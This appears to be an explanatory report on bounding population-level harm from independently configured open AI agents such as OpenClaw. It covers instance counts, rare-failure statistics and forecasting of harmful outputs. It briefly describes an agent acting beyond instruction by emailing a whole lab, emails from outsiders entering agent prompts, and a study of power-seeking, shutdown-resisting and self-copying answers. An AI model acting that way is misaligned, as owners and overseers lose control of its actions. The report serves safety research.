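# Safety guarantees for very large populations of independently configured AI agents

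## What open agents are and how many are running

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out actions chosen by a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. These actions can include reading a file, sending an email or running a command. Many people use agents as a service on a company's servers. The owner of an open agent instead installs and configures it on a laptop or a rented server and leaves it running, with no central operator watching it.

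At least tens of thousands of people were running open agents in 2026, and probably many more. A failure that occurs in one task in ten million will almost certainly not show up in a test, but it will happen every week in a large enough population of agents. The safety question is whether anyone can guarantee in advance a numerical limit on the total harm these agents cause.

The best-known open agent is OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, raised trademark concerns, so the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces its growth on GitHub, where programmers share code and give stars to projects they like. OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars in four days. By 3 March it had passed React, a web-programming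 library that took ten years to collect 243,000, and by late April it had more than 360,000. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports that 933 people contributed to version 2.0, which came out on 30 August.

### What the owner decides

OpenClaw is an agent framework, a program that connects a model to tools, memory and messages. It does not include a model, so the owner's first decision is which one to use. Version 2.0 can use an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key (a code that gives a program paid access to a company's model) or a model stored on the owner's computer.

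Most of the rest is plain text. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a page of the official documentation, lists the files in an agent's home folder. AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, and SOUL.md describes the persona, tone and boundaries. Memory consists of daily logs and a curated MEMORY.md for information that should last. Both the owner and the agent can edit all of these files.

The owner then connects mailboxes, calendars and messaging accounts, and decides whether the agent must ask before it acts or may "allow always" for a whole type of action. Li and colleagues note that commands run with the full rights of the owner's user account, and that the home folder does not confine them unless the owner has switched on a sandbox (a sealed-off area for running programs). Finally, the owner can add skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a task. Owners share these through a public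 registry, ClawHub, which had more than 40,000 of them by April 2026.

All of this makes up the agent's configuration, and one running copy of the agent is an instance. Two instances of OpenClaw may share little beyond the framework.

Configurations also change after setup. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says this generation of agents is distinguished by self-extension, the ability to install skills from a marketplace or modify their own code. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, gives examples in *OpenClaw AI Agents*. When the lab's agents needed email, they installed and configured software that bridges to an encrypted mail service, began sending mail and wrote down the procedure for later, without anyone telling them how. One of them, Mira, emailed everybody in the lab before anyone told it to stop. So even an owner who chose every setting carefully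 may not know exactly what is running a month later.

### One instance, one task

In Rudolph's example of a modest setup, a parent's agent watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when something important arrives. The parent could set this up by connecting the mailbox and the Telegram account and telling the agent in a chat what to look for.

The agent stays idle until its next heartbeat, a timed wake-up that comes about every 30 minutes in Bau Lab's account. The gateway, OpenClaw's always-on component, then assembles a prompt. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), the prompt includes the chat history, the skills and the permitted tools; it also includes the instruction files. The gateway sends the prompt to the model, which returns a request to use a tool to fetch the unread mail.

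The gateway runs that tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Suppose there are three new emails, and one is about a maths test that has been moved to Thursday. The model then requests a tool to send a Telegram message about the test, and the gateway sends it. Finally, the model requests a tool to add a line to the day's log, so that it doesn't bring up the test again at the next heartbeat.

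That is one run, meaning one task carried out by one instance, and runs are the natural unit for counting failures. In this run the loop ran three or four times. Li and colleagues point out that OpenClaw sets no limit on the number of loops by default.

Another owner's instance could have gone a different way at nearly every step. A small model on an old laptop might misread the date. A more trusting parent might let the agent answer the school. In Rudolph's second example, the owner's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the agent searches the mailbox for the receipt and writes back to him. It is the same program, but now it rummages through years of mail and sends what it finds to somebody else. (And in both cases the emails are text from outsiders, placed in the same prompt as the owner's instructions.)

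### Who can see it happen

A company that hosts an agent runs every copy on servers it controls, so it can log each run, change the instructions for all its customers within hours, and shut down every copy. OpenAI describes this kind of arrangement for persistent agents that it runs itself. The arrangement includes central control services, sandboxing, automatic review, agent identity, and observability (records good enough to reconstruct what an agent did).

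For OpenClaw, nobody is in that position. How much any outsider can see depends mainly on where the model runs.

If the owner uses a hosted model, every prompt goes to the company that provides it. In the school example, Anthropic or OpenAI would receive the parent's instructions, the three emails and the wording of the Telegram message. The provider can refuse a request or close the account, but it sees only the text that passes through its model. If a tool does something on the parent's computer and the result never returns in a prompt, the provider has no way to know. It also can't stop the gateway, because the owner can connect it to a competitor's model.

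An owner can also do without the provider by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. No data then leaves the machine unless the owner adds cloud services or other outside connections, according to NVIDIA, whose hardware many such owners use. The parent in the example has added two connections, to the mail company and Telegram. Both would still handle their ordinary traffic, but neither would receive the prompt, and the only record of why the agent acted as it did would be on the parent's own disk. Some owners combine local and cloud models. OpenClaw's *Ollama*, the guide to connecting a popular program for running models at home, lists local models, cloud models or both as options.

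OpenClaw's developers deliberately collect very little data from installations. By default, an installation sends them only a daily request to check for a newer version. OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks* lists the request's contents as the version, the operating system and a few similar technical details. The request has no identifier, so two requests from one machine on successive days look the same as requests from two machines. An owner can turn the request off with a single setting.

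Employers sometimes know more than the developers do about where agents are running. The security firm CrowdStrike says in *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* that its software can use network lookups to detect OpenClaw on staff computers and the outside models it may be using. The software covers only the computers of CrowdStrike's customers.

### How many there are

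No register of instances exists, so outsiders have counted the ones they can reach. Scanning companies send requests to addresses across the internet and record which replies look like OpenClaw's control page. An instance that replies this way is called "exposed". The scans count only exposed instances, and the published figures differ widely.

The first widely used count came from the scanning company Censys, whose *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week before. Its query looked for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". The project had been renamed OpenClaw two days earlier, so the query would have missed any copy whose page already had the new name.

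The next count came from SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security. Its report *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* says the firm found more than 40,000 exposed instances in its first 24 hours of scanning, and that the number kept rising. It is unclear what unit was counted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses, which would mean that many addresses host several. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) treats the two numbers as earlier and later counts of one growing total. A later snapshot of about 42,900 addresses, relayed by the security vendor Penligent, fits SiliconANGLE's version better.

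Three days after SiliconANGLE's article, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026), written for the security company Bitdefender, put the number of exposed instances above 135,000. The number may really have tripled in three days, since Censys had just seen it grow twentyfold in a week. But a scanner that starts checking more ports, or recognising more versions of the control page, would produce the same jump, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

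The March figures differ even more. On 31 March the security blog CyberDesserts ran its own query on Censys's data and found 63,070 live instances, all but 65 of them on OpenClaw's standard port (the numbered channel on which a program listens). The resulting post, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), presents this as a 53% fall from SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and attributes much of the fall to owners who had tightened their settings. This compares one company's scan in February with another's in March, which is weak evidence of a trend. The post argues more convincingly that when an owner closes the port, the agent drops out of the count but keeps running.

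For the same late-March days, Li and colleagues report roughly 500,000 internet-facing instances, eight times as many. This number is doubtful because their list of usage figures also gives more than 500,000 *running* instances. Both can be true only if nearly every running copy of a program designed for private use on a personal computer is open to the internet. More likely, one number was reported under both descriptions. The same list gives over 3 million monthly active users, or about six people per instance of a personal assistant. The basis for that figure is unclear, because OpenClaw's telemetry does not measure active users.

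The scanning firm Bitsight saw over 30,000 instances in its first analysis period, according to *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. The country shares on its live page, *Openclaw Products Global Footprint*, imply a total of about 70,000. The public *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, from fanweixiao, lists 605,904 instances alongside an advertisement for a commercial agent-hosting service.

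| Date (2026 where known) | Figure | What counts as one | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | an instance seen during the period | Bitsight |
| 31 January | 21,639 | a control page with either of two old titles | Censys |
| early February | 40,214 | an instance (or possibly an address) | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 12 February | over 135,000 | an internet-facing instance | Constantinescu |
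| late March | about 500,000 | an internet-facing instance | Li and colleagues |
| 31 March | 63,070 | a live reply on one of four ports | CyberDesserts |
| undated live page | about 70,000 | an "observation" | Bitsight |
| undated | 605,904 | an entry on a public list | fanweixiao |

Even a perfect scan for OpenClaw would miss many open agents. It would not detect an agent on a home computer that accepts connections only from that computer, or one whose owner reaches it through an encrypted tunnel, as OpenClaw's documentation recommends. Censys found no authoritative figures on how many owners use the most popular tunnelling service. The scan would also miss OpenClaw's forks, rewrites and imitations, of which Li and colleagues count more than 50 within three months. Nor would it find separate open agents such as Hermes Agent, which owners set up with similar text files, as Nous Research's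 *Which File Does What?* shows.

Nobody knows what fraction of instances is exposed, so the total can't be calculated from the 63,070 exposed ones. It would be about 630,000 if one in ten is exposed, and over 3 million if one in fifty is.

Download counts are a worse measure of how many agents are running. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reports 4.7 million downloads in a single week, and its headline treats each download as a different person. But one owner may download every release, and OpenClaw had shipped 106 releases in 230 days before version 2.0, by Rudolph's count. Automated software tests also download programs, and OpenClaw's developers exclude such tests from their own statistics because they would outnumber real operators "by orders of magnitude".

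Moltbook is a social network for agents. A researcher whom Fortune (2026) interviewed in early February put the number of agents there at 770,000. The security firm Tenable examined the site that month and found no easy way to tell what share of the accounts were agents, people posing as agents, or spam bots.

A better count may come from the OpenClaw project. Its developers have written a counter that would tally installations without identifying them, but the OpenClaw telemetry page shows that they have not switched it on. If they did, it would still miss every owner who has turned off update checks. For now, a fairly solid lower bound is some 60,000 to 70,000 exposed instances of one framework, and higher estimates run into the millions.

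### What a guarantee would have to state

This uncertainty about the number of instances affects any safety guarantee. An instance with a heartbeat every 30 minutes wakes 48 times a day, so 63,070 instances wake about 3 million times a day and 500,000 instances wake 24 million times. Even if the failure rate, the probability that one run ends in a specified harm, were the same in both populations, the larger one would produce about eight times as many failures. Population risk here means how many such harms all instances together cause in a given time, and how large those harms are.

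A safety guarantee is an upper limit on population risk, stated with its confidence level and assumptions. A hypothetical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, open agents will make fewer than ten unauthorised payments over $1,000 per month, provided that no more than a million instances are running and their owners configure them much as the testers did. Without the confidence level, nobody can tell how much evidence supports the limit. The assumptions matter just as much, and nobody can currently check whether more than a million instances are running.

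There are roughly four positions on what to do. The first is to measure rare failures before release, well enough to estimate the failure rate. The second is to change the model weights, the parameters that all copies of a model share, so that dangerous behaviour is hard to elicit under any configuration. The third is to control access to chokepoints (payment, identity and computing power), which many agents need and few organisations run. The fourth is that no guarantee is available, and that effort should go into preparing for failures.

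## From one agent's failure rate to the risk of a population

Let p be the failure rate per run for some specified harm, such as an unauthorised payment. Assume for now that runs fail independently, so that the outcome of one run gives no information about any other. (Agents that share a model, or that read the same malicious message, may well violate this.)

If each run fails with probability p, the expected number of failures over n runs is np. All n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), so this chance is about 1 − e^(−np). Butler and Finelli derive the same formula for control software that handles many inputs a second in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The approximation depends only on np, so ten times as many agents have the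 same effect as a failure rate ten times higher.

Suppose a million agents each do 50 runs a day, with p = 10^-8, or one failure in 100 million runs. Together they do 50 million runs a day, so they average np = 0.5 failures a day, or about 180 a year. The chance of at least one failure on any given day is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

A single owner would wait about 5,500 years for a failure, so one who has used an agent daily for a year without trouble has learned almost nothing about whether the population is safe.

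The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. Their footnote gives the chance of at least one harmful output as np, the number of queries times the chance per query, which is 1. That is the expected number per day. The chance of at least one in a day is only 63%, because some days have two or more and others have none.

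The same calculation can give the failure rate required to keep a population's risk tolerable. Aviation regulators ask that critical systems on civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in 10^9 operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has a chance of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is less extravagant than it sounds.

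The hypothetical guarantee for agents is fewer than ten unauthorised payments a month from a million instances. At 50 runs a day each, the instances do 1.5 billion runs a month. For the count to stay below ten in 95% of months, the expected number of unauthorised payments must be no more than about 5.4 a month, so p, the probability of one per run, must be no more than about 3.6 × 10^-9.

The hard part is estimating p. If p were known and failures were independent, predicting the number of failures would be straightforward. A population that averages 180 failures a year would have between about 155 and 210 in most years.

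### What a clean test can certify

The best possible test result is no failures in n runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3.0, so the limit is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

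Statisticians call this the rule of three. The statistician James Hanley set it out for doctors in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every practising surgeon. Drug companies also use it, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

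Certifying a failure rate of p = 10^-8 takes about 300 million runs without a failure. The table gives the figures for other failure rates, again for a million agents that each do 50 runs a day.

| Failure rate p | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one per day | Expected failures per year | Clean runs needed to certify p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 50 | nearly 100% | 18,000 | 3 million |
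| 10^-7 | 5 | 99% | 1,800 | 30 million |
| 10^-8 | 0.5 | 39% | 180 | 300 million |
| 10^-9 | 0.05 | 5% | 18 | 3 billion |
| 10^-10 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 1.8 | 30 billion |

To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures over some period is below one, a tester needs three times as many failure-free test runs as the population will do in that period. For one year of this population, that is about 55 billion runs.

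The upper limit applies to the expected number of failures, and the actual number can be higher. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise people who read the rule as a promise of at most three events in a future sample. The opposite mistake is to treat the limit as a forecast. After 300 million clean runs, the test has not ruled out 180 failures a year, but the true number may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later predictions. They prefer to combine the test results with everything else known about the risk.

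A run should also count as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before interpreting a report of zero harms. If an agent forwards a private email to the wrong person, the run looks clean unless someone checks where the email went, and checking 300 million runs may cost more than doing them.

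### How far current AI tests get

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of AI safety tests. The largest has 2,100 items. If a model passes all of them, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.14%. If one item counts as one run, that limit is compatible with about 71,000 failures a day in the population of a million agents. For a model that passes all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the limit is 0.57%. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass all 520 about 95% of the time.

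Tests of agents work on a similar scale. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that records whether an agent causes damage, is designed for a few hundred runs per condition, to support a claim that agents cause damage in less than 1% of runs. That is a sensible number for comparing designs, but far too few to show a failure rate as low as 10^-8.

Kaur still sees value in the tests. If a harm occurs in 1% of responses, 299 prompts without a harmful response are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%, and seven of the eight test sets are larger than that. Kaur also argues that a skilled attack can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. If a team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign by that team would provide about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts without a harmful response in a test for a one-in-a-thousand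 harm.

This is a good reason to hire skilled attackers, but it only partly helps with the population problem. The failed campaign is evidence that the model belongs to the safe group, but it doesn't give the failure rate per run, which is needed to calculate np.

If each run took one minute and cost one cent, the 300 million runs would cost $3 million, and 10,000 copies working in parallel would finish them in three weeks. A large AI company could afford that. Butler and Finelli allow for this kind of exception, in which testers can run a slow system much faster than real time. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that quantifying software reliability is practical in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

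An agent with a failure rate of exactly 10^-8 would pass the test only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about 3.5 × 10^-10, nearly 30 times lower than the 10^-8 limit. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 474 million runs in total to support the same limit.

The result also applies only to the version tested. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't except by running the repaired program for a long time without failure. OpenClaw's developers put out a new release about every two days, so by the end of a three-week test, the tested version would be about ten releases behind.

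### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem well before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a failure-free record can justify. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for some time without failing. On their analysis, the observer should give even odds that the program will run equally long again without failing. An observer who wants even odds of 10^9 hours without failure therefore has to watch 10^9 failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years.

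The result is just as discouraging for agents. After 300 million clean test runs, the observer should give even odds that the next 300 million will also be clean, and a million agents complete that many runs in six days. The same formula gives the population less than a 2% chance of getting through a year without a failure.

An observer who starts out more confident could claim more, but would need grounds for that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini work through a case in which the observer wants a median time to failure of a million hours and will test for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. The paper also considers other kinds of evidence (a good development process, mathematical proofs, experience with similar products) and concludes that these help only modestly.

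Finding and fixing bugs doesn't get around the limit either, because testers tend to find the common bugs first. In data from some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Someone testing one copy would be very unlikely to see any given one of these faults, but a million copies running continuously would together trigger each one about 200 times a year.

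Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in the same year by calculating how long a test would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for a failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

In the 2010s the question came up again for self-driving cars. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse, which follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Once deaths occur, it would take about 8.8 billion miles to estimate the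 rate to within 20%, and 11 billion to have a good chance of showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers.

This does not mean that the systems are dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini note that some products containing complex software proved extremely reliable, such as the American telephone network's switches, which for years reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. People knew this from the operating records of very many copies. Open agents also exist in many copies, but nobody is collecting their operating records.

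### When agents differ

So far we have assumed that every agent has the same failure rate, but in practice the rate presumably differs between configurations. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from one site to another. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request to a language model, without trying to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

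Suppose 99.9% of the million agents have a failure rate of 10^-9 per run and the other 0.1% have a rate of 10^-5, perhaps because their owners have paired a weak model with permission to make payments without asking. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real spread. The 999,000 ordinary agents do about 50 million runs a day and cause an average of 0.05 failures a day. The 1,000 risky ones do 50,000 runs a day and cause an average of 0.5. The risky 0.1% of agents therefore cause about 91% of the failures.

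The average failure rate is 1.1 × 10^-8, slightly higher than in the first example, although almost every agent is ten times safer. Making the ordinary agents perfect would prevent only 9% of the failures. If the risky agents each did 500 runs a day while the others still did 50, the risky agents' share of the failures would rise from 91% to 99%. The average therefore has to weight each agent by its number of runs.

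A tester could easily miss the risky group. A random sample of 100 configurations has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of containing at least one risky configuration. To raise that chance to 95%, the tester would need to sample about 3,000 configurations (by the rule of three again, 3/0.001 = 3,000).

This makes a false all-clear much more likely than the stated confidence level implies. Suppose the tester runs each of the 100 configurations 3 million times, or 300 million runs in total. If all the runs are clean, the rule of three appears to put the average failure rate below 10^-8 with 95% confidence. The true average is above that, so a clean result should occur less than 5% of the time. It would actually occur about 67% of the time, because there is a 90.5% chance that all 100 configurations are ordinary, and ordinary configurations have a 74% chance of getting through 300 million runs without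 a failure.

Three million runs of one configuration do not provide 3 million separate pieces of evidence about the population. Kaur describes a milder form of this problem in existing benchmarks, which contain many prompts produced from each template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, a benchmark's effective sample size is only about 29% of its nominal size.

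In principle, a tester could solve this by drawing a new configuration at random for every run. The rule of three would then apply to the population average, however much the agents differ. But the tester would need a list of the configurations owners are running, and no such list exists. Drawing 300 million times from a million agents also means about 300 runs per agent, which is as much work as the whole population normally does in six days, so the test would amount to a monitored deployment.

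### What a guarantee has to bound

A guarantee could limit the average failure rate, the failure rate of the worst configuration, or the severity of a failure.

The expected number of failures is the total number of runs times the average failure rate, with each agent's rate weighted by its number of runs. This is true for any mixture of agents, but a limit on the average depends on the mixture. If a few thousand more owners adopt the risky configuration next month, the limit no longer holds, even though no individual agent has changed.

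A limit on the worst configuration's failure rate would still hold after that change, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. It is also much harder to meet. In the example, the worst rate is 10^-5. Based on that rate alone, the population might have up to 500 failures a day, about 900 times the actual number. Lowering the limit to half a failure a day would require a rate below 10^-8 for every configuration that any owner might choose.

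Even a correct average failure rate is misleading for harm that takes several steps. Suppose an agent has to fail twice in a row to cause harm, and each step fails one time in a thousand on average. If the two steps are independent, the harm occurs once in a million attempts. But if one configuration in a thousand fails every time and the rest never do, each step has the same average failure rate and the harm occurs once in a thousand attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with this structure to show that a cap on averages is too weak for its guarantee, and instead requires the cap to hold after every possible history.

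Their paper also shows how much the guarantee depends on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Suppose a dangerous task has four steps, and in testing the agent fails all ten of its tries at each step. The goal is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever completing the task. The test supports that claim for at least 169 attempts at single steps if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Open agents are probably closer to the second case, since they write down what they have done and read it at the next heartbeat.

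Severity needs its own limit because rare failures can cause most of the damage. Suppose the 180 failures a year are unauthorised payments of $1,000 each, totalling $180,000, and one run in a trillion destroys something worth $100 million. That rarer failure would happen about once in 55 years but would cost $1.8 million a year on average, ten times as much as the payments. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) lists some ways a single run could do severe harm, including deleting a company's live database and making an irreversible financial transaction.

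More severe harms also tend to be harder to test for. Kalra and Paddock estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that they match human drivers on crashes, 3.9 million without an injury to show it for injuries, and 275 million without a death to show it for deaths. Showing that an agent fails no more than once in a trillion runs would take 3 trillion runs without a failure.

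A guarantee for open agents has to name each harm and its size, and limit the harm's average rate across configurations, weighted by how many runs each configuration has. It also has to either state the mixture of configurations it assumes or hold for the worst mixture. For payments of $1,000, a large and expensive test might be enough to support such a guarantee, if the tester knows the mixture. Direct testing is not feasible for the worst harms, where Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* warns that a single failure could be catastrophic. Any numerical limit on those harms would have to come from extrapolating beyond the test set or from a more efficient way of measuring tiny probabilities.

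## Forecasting the worst inputs from a small test

A test with no failures can still help predict future ones, because some inputs came closer to causing a failure than others. If a tester can measure how close each input came, and the highest measurements follow a pattern, the tester can extend that pattern to untested inputs. The best argument for measuring rare failures before release is that this method needs about a thousand test inputs instead of 300 million clean runs, and can give a warning before anything has gone wrong.

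In 2025, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for making such forecasts. Anthropic compares it to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold the water is further down.

More realistic tests do not remove the need to extrapolate. OpenAI estimates how often a model misbehaves by simulating its deployment with realistic prompts, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), the simulation cannot measure the frequency of sufficiently rare events precisely.

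### How close an input comes to failing

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request sent 100,000 times might produce 99,999 refusals and one harmful answer. An input's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that the model produces a specified behaviour in response to that input. The population's failure rate is the average of p over all the inputs that agents receive.

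For some behaviours, a tester can measure p without ever seeing a failure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a sentence gives the chance that the model would write exactly that sentence. So the tester picks a harmful sentence and calculates its probability as a reply to each test input, which takes one pass through the model per input.

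The method then converts p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, whereas a straight line drawn through the probabilities themselves would soon pass 1, the highest possible probability. At p = 10^-6, −log p is 13.8 and the score is −2.63. At p = 10^-4, they are 9.2 and −2.22.

### Why the highest scores should lie on a line

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, such as the worst flood in a century. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the rescaled maximum of independent draws from one distribution approaches one of only three types of distribution as the number of draws grows. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding a value x is 1 − e^(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, this is almost exactly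 e^(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm, −x/β + μ/β, is a straight line in x.

Let S be the fraction of inputs that score above s. The method assumes that log S = a·s + b for high scores. The slope a is negative because fewer inputs exceed a higher score.

Anthropic argues for the Gumbel type over the other two by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Searching through n inputs for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, with −log p in the role of the error, so a similar line might appear. This makes the assumption plausible, but its main support has to come from experiments.

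The tester fits the line by least squares to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 inputs, these run from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Let Q be the score that one input in n exceeds, so that S = 1/n at Q. Then −log n = aQ + b, which rearranges to

Q = −(log n + b)/a, with a negative.

The formula in the paper has log n − b in the brackets, which does not follow from the line above it. The example below confirms that it is a misprint.

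### A worked forecast

Suppose the top 1% of test inputs reach p = 10^-6 and the top 0.1% reach p = 10^-4. Going from one input in 100 to one in 1,000 then cuts −log p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the score follows a straight line in log n, it rises by the same amount for every factor of ten in n. Because the score is −log(−log p), each of these rises cuts −log p by a third of its current value.

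| One input in | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 10^-6 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 10^-4 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The formula gives the same answer. The two measured points give a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, so for a million inputs Q is −1.004, which corresponds to p = 6.5%. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give p = 98.6% for the top 1% of inputs, where the test measured p as one in a million.

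Anthropic derives three measures of risk from the line. The first is the worst-query risk, which is the highest p among n inputs, here about 6.5% for a million inputs. The second is the behaviour frequency, which is the fraction of inputs whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one input in 2.4 billion would fail more than half the time.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n inputs gets one reply. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the population formula from the previous section with a separate failure rate pᵢ for each input. A million inputs from the example would produce about 1.3 failures on average, so the chance of at least one is nearly three in four. The riskiest thousand inputs account for about 84% of the expected failures.

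If the tester had run each of the 1,000 test inputs once, the chance of seeing any failure would have been well below 1%. But the forecast from the same inputs correctly predicts failures at a million inputs, provided that the fitted line still holds at that scale.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, all designed to extract instructions. The researchers divided the requests into many pairs of sets, each with a test set of 100 to 1,000 requests and a set of 10,000 to 90,000 standing in for deployment. They made a forecast from each test set and compared it with what the matching deployment set contained. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each.

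A simpler forecast, included for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What the forecast predicts | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 test requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

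The line's forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give developers false confidence. Larger tests improved the line's forecasts considerably but hardly improved the bell curve's, as one would expect if the shape of the tail can't be inferred from the bulk of the scores.

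These are good results for such a small test, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts are within a factor of ten, the rest must be off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A safety guarantee needs an upper limit with a confidence level, but this method gives only a single best guess. Anthropic lists uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

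A second experiment came closer to the situation of open agents by varying part of the configuration. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that tell a model what role to play, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. On questions where no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18. A multiple-choice answer may differ from what an agent does with real tools, and real owners' configurations vary in many more ways than these prompts did.

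### Forecasts that need failures first

Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence misses the many other ways to word the same instructions. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted how many contained a key piece of the harmful answer. When fewer than ten requests had produced such a reply, they drew 500 instead. Their forecasts for the worst request were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. They correctly forecast 75% of the cases in which the worst request in deployment succeeded more than half the time but no test request had.

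But a request that never produces a failure in 500 tries has a measured p of zero, which gives no usable score. Fitting a line to ten scores therefore takes ten requests that have each already produced a failure. The forecast can predict how much worse things will get, but only after the first failures have occurred.

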